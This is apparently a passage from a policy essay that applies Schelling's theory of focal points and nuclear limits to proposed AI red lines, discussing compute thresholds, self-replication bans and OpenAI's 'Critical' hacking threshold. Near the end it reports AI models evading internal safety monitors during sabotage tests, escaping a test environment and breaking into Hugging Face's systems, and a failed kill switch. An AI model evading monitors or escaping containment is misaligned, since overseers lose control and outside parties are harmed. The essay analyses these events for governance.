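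Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought the plan would fail. He said in a 1983 interview that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six, and then the United States would use twelve, and that eventually somebody would decide it was better to get the advantage of a full first strike.

This is very close to Schelling's argument about limits of degree. If ten nuclear weapons is not a natural place to stop, neither is three. The memo is consistent with part of his appendix, where he urged any government that used nuclear weapons first to think more about precedent than about the battlefield. But once one side had crossed the line, Schelling could offer no other limit that both sides would easily recognise. His plan relied on fear of general war to stop the exchange, and the same fear could have led either side to strike first.

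Gavin sees a wider contradiction in Schelling, who wanted to reduce the danger of unintended war in his work on arms control but recommended exploiting it in his work on coercion. Gavin also quotes a passage in *Arms and Influence* about a possible coercive attack on China, where Schelling thought the issues might matter as much as the damage to the tradition of non-use, or more. Schelling evidently valued the tradition but thought a government might still decide to give it up, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a taboo.

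The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965, using conventional weapons to increase pressure by degrees. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense and a friend of Schelling's, planned the gradual increases as signals to persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. North Vietnam kept up its support. Perhaps it is hard to infer a demand or a stopping place from a small increase in bombing. North Vietnam's leaders may also have understood the message and decided that the war was worth the damage.

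### Ukraine and nuclear testing

Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons in its war in Ukraine. Lieber and Press see this as part of a pattern of countries relying on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces. Such threats may weaken the line between nuclear and other weapons by making nuclear use sound like an ordinary option. But they also depend on that line, since a threat to use a small nuclear weapon is frightening largely because people see it as different from a large conventional one.

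The war has broken another limit that Schelling took very seriously. In *Arms and Influence* he described the borders of the United States and the Soviet Union as an "ultimate threshold", and noted that "limited war" had usually meant a war that left both homelands alone. Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. That November, Russia widened the conditions under which its published doctrine allows nuclear use. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck air bases deep inside Russia and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either attack with a nuclear weapon.

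So the nuclear line held after the territorial one had failed, much as the limits on bombing held in Korea after both armies had crossed the 38th parallel. The comparison is imperfect, because Schelling had in mind attacks by one superpower on the other, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russia also had practical reasons not to use them. A nuclear strike would have risked a Western military response and the loss of Chinese and Indian goodwill, and it might have gained Russia little on a long front with few concentrated targets.

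The dispute over nuclear testing bears more directly on Schelling's advice. In 2005 he argued that the best reason for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was symbolic, because ratification by nearly 200 countries would greatly strengthen the convention against using nuclear weapons, even though the treaty was nominally only about tests. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its own ratification in November 2023. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but President Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations.

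An underground explosion would probably kill nobody, and it would break no rule about how to fight a war. By Schelling's reasoning, it could still weaken the line by helping people get used to nuclear explosions. Opponents of using nuclear explosions to move earth had the same worry. If Schelling was right that merely discussing a ban would do some good, even talk of new tests might be harmful.

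## The use of the argument for AI red lines

In AI governance, a red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that advocates of the line want governments to prohibit outright. Some of these advocates have turned to Schelling for help in choosing red lines. Rival AI companies and countries face a problem like that of his two commanders, because each might accept a limit if it expected the others to keep to it, but none wants to stop alone.

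One proposal starts from Schelling's Nobel lecture. Whether a weapon is nuclear is a yes-or-no question, and the proposed counterpart for AI is "How big is it?" The models behind recent progress are all large, so someone with no technical training can learn something about the danger by asking about size, provided the answer is truthful. But this question has many possible answers, so someone still has to choose a number as the limit.

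*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why that is hard. (A Schelling point is a focal point, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.) People distort a policy as they pass it on, and companies lobby for exceptions. A policy survives this if someone who hears a garbled version can still work out what everyone else supports. "Shut it all down", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand, meets this test. A demand to shut it all down *if* models show unprompted deception does not, because each party can interpret the condition to suit itself. A ban on training above a stated number of operations has a similar weakness, because nobody can say why it should be that number rather than another. The number therefore becomes a focal point only once people have converged on it.

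The same reasoning can also support an AI race. The post describes "We must beat China" as another focal point, and as self-fulfilling, because the more the United States acts on it, the more reason China has to compete. Similarly, in Schelling's exercise on nuclear limits, "no limits at all" was as simple an answer as "no nuclear weapons".

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Most people who call for red lines don't rely on Schelling. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its campaign page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article supporting the Call, bases its case on the danger of irreversible harm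 and of a race to the bottom on safety. It treats choosing a line as a technical job, in which experts mark one point where a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it clearly isn't, then study the cases in between until little ambiguity remains. Schelling would have worried that the grey area would invite salami tactics before the experts finished.

The Call names no specific line, which started an argument in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's organisers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was glad of the project overall but wrote that none of the lines under discussion seemed "very red" to him. For example, the UN Secretary-General had told the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka thought existing systems already lowered those barriers slightly, and asked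 whether the Secretary-General therefore wanted to ban all AI development immediately.

Segerie replied that this was not one of the campaign's lines, so Habryka turned to the examples on its website. He said that companies and governments already used AI for mass surveillance, and that models were getting steadily better at tests of self-replication, with no natural threshold. He then made up some red lines, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population. He thought they were terrible policies, but he could not see how their form differed from that of the campaign's examples.

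Segerie answered that the organisers had deliberately left the lines open, and that negotiators could settle them later. The organisers were unsure of the wording themselves, and he thought naming a specific line would probably have ended the project. He argued that if AI has no natural threshold, people should create one, because otherwise developers may reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by small steps. He pointed to nuclear power and aviation, where regulators accept some stated risk, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. He didn't mind if the figure was ten times higher or lower, as long as there was a threshold.

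This is a good answer where somebody can enforce the number. An airline meets a safety standard because a regulator can ground its planes, not because it expects its rivals to meet the standard too. Schelling was writing about enemies with no authority above them, and governments negotiating over AI are closer to that position than to the airline's. Segerie wants an inspection agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy. This would help, but inspectors can only report a breach, and other governments must still respond to it.

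He also cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that rivals can cooperate to prevent the worst outcomes. The treaty partly supports both sides of the argument. It recognises only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Negotiators invented the date, as Segerie would expect, but they tied it to an event that either has happened or hasn't.

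### Four candidate lines

Schelling's argument suggests asking whether a line is discrete and unique, whether rivals could see a breach, and whether they share an interest in stopping there. Four much-discussed candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Discrete and unique? | Could rivals see a breach? | Shared interest in stopping there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations | Discrete, but many other numbers would do | Only in part | Weak |
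| No autonomous self-replication | The act is discrete; the ability is not | Perhaps, if copies spread outside the developer's computers | Strong for uncontrolled copying, weak for self-improvement |
| No AI control over nuclear launch | Largely | Hardly at all | Strong |
| No superintelligence | Simple to state, hard to locate | Not reliably | Disputed |

A compute threshold is a rule that applies when training a model takes more than a stated number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The model's developer then has extra duties but may go ahead, so this is not yet a red line. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. Both are round numbers, and neither stands out more than the other.

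Compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He added that people tend to overestimate the figure. If outsiders misjudge how much compute a leading company's models took to train, rivals would have trouble telling whether it had kept to a compute limit.

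In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed a different measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would adopt common limits on this and other measures, and would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This partly resembles tacit bargaining, since each company would act on its own and could watch whether others did the same, but perplexity is a matter of degree, like miles advanced or bombs dropped. Anthropic's chief scientist published his company's figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but he also warns that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity doesn't depend on the second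 stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a company could presumably keep to the limit and still build a more capable model.

Self-replication looks more promising. According to the article supporting the Call, it is easier to define than "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions. An AI system copying itself onto someone else's computers is a discrete event. But the campaign's example of a red line would prohibit systems *capable* of replicating or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation, and those abilities develop gradually. According to Segerie, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in 2026, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. A company could comply with a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement by keeping one employee who approves whatever the AI suggests.

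The ban on AI control over nuclear launch is the most like "no gas". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could easily check the other's command system, and a president with a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation might control the decision only in name. Still, a government has good reason to keep humans in charge whatever its rival does, because it doesn't want its own weapons launched by mistake. That makes the line easier to keep, but also less dependent on the expectations Schelling thought essential. The main reason a government might cross it is fear that a first strike would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, in case that happened.

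"No superintelligence" is easy to say and remember, but Segerie himself calls superintelligence very blurry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes their proposal as requiring companies to have safeguards before each step up in capability. Such a series of steps has many possible stopping places, none of them conspicuous. A complete ban avoids that problem but works only if all the rivals would rather stop than race. UN leaders in October 1950 saw little reason to stop at the 38th parallel while they expected to win, and a company or government that expects to win the race to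 superintelligence may see little reason to stop either.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Segerie told Habryka that some precise red lines already existed, and quoted two from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. Under the one on self-improvement, a model would reach the "Critical" level if, for example, it produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept that up for several months. This is precise, but it has the problem Schelling saw in numerical limits, since a quarter would have done about as well as a fifth.

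The other concerned hacking. A model would reach Critical if, without human intervention, it could find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop ways to exploit them. It would also reach Critical if it could plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified them.

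OpenAI reached this line about 16 months after it published the framework. The sequence was:

- **7 August 2026:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model in development. It paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls, and let other work continue.
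- **18 August:** It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.
- **28 August:** It restarted a large training run that it had paused.
- **1 September:** It declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.
- **3 September:** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

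Outside testing also found a large gain in hacking ability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three sets of tests.

The definition of Critical had not changed by September, but OpenAI was changing the policy around it. The company seems to have reached Critical before it finished deciding what that level would require. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

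Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads "halt". It did not stop all development of Astra, but the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decided what was adequate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also had other protections, including monitors that read the model's reasoning. But its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A different judge might have required stronger safeguards before release.

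"Critical" was therefore a checkpoint where OpenAI had to satisfy itself before going on, whereas a red line would have prohibited such a model outright. The checkpoint probably had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of the work and tightened its security. But it is hard to say how much, because two other OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI itself links the two-week pause to that incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again later in September after another model escaped. An escape may be a better trigger than a judgement about ability, because it is a discrete event that is hard to explain away.

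### How AI differs from war

Hacking ability has no obvious boundary like a river. In one set of Irregular's tests, Sol solved 17% of the hard challenges and Astra solved 39%, and neither solved any in the most difficult category. OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level and Sol below it, but a rival could not have told from these scores alone where the boundary lay. But companies release models one at a time, and the difference between two of them can be abrupt. In another set of Irregular's tests, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. A pass mark of 50% would have separated the two models, but everyone would first have to agree on the test and the mark.

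Companies can also cross a line in private. Anthropic's figures covered three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that the last was markedly more capable than anything the company had released. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. The American government knew about the Soviet pilots over Korea and could see that other limits still held, whereas an AI company may not know what its rivals are doing and may assume the worst.

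Even restraint can be hard to recognise. After OpenAI's August pause, Segerie urged Anthropic to announce one too, if only for a week, to set a precedent. Another participant in his thread suspected that OpenAI had given up very little, because its training was producing models too badly behaved to sell. Others can see the land an army gives up when it stops at a river, but a company that pauses training has to persuade them that it wanted to continue.

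A limit on AI might also have to bind several companies and governments, whereas Schelling's commanders had one opponent each, and one defector could undo it. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a rival released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remained more protective than the rival. One reply is that few organisations can afford to build the most capable models, and that those organisations answer to shareholders, regulators or voters. The line against nuclear use has also held among several nuclear powers, although they could threaten each other with retaliation in kind. It is less clear what the equivalent threat would be for a company that trains a forbidden model.

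The parties can talk, and this difference helps Segerie's argument most. A treaty can contain definitions that nobody would guess, so the lack of a natural threshold is a weaker objection to a negotiated limit than to a tacit one. Negotiators also tend towards conspicuous outcomes, but less than Schelling expected. Getting governments to negotiate may be the harder part. When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2025, almost every member favoured some kind of regulation or red line, according to Segerie, but the United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI.

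In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Call's deadline, there was no sign of a general agreement on red lines. Segerie reports one advance during the year, when France got the Security Council to take up loss of control over AI as a question of international security for the first time. France proposed independent evaluation of models, oversight, and legal liability for companies, all of which would regulate AI development without prohibiting any particular kind of AI.
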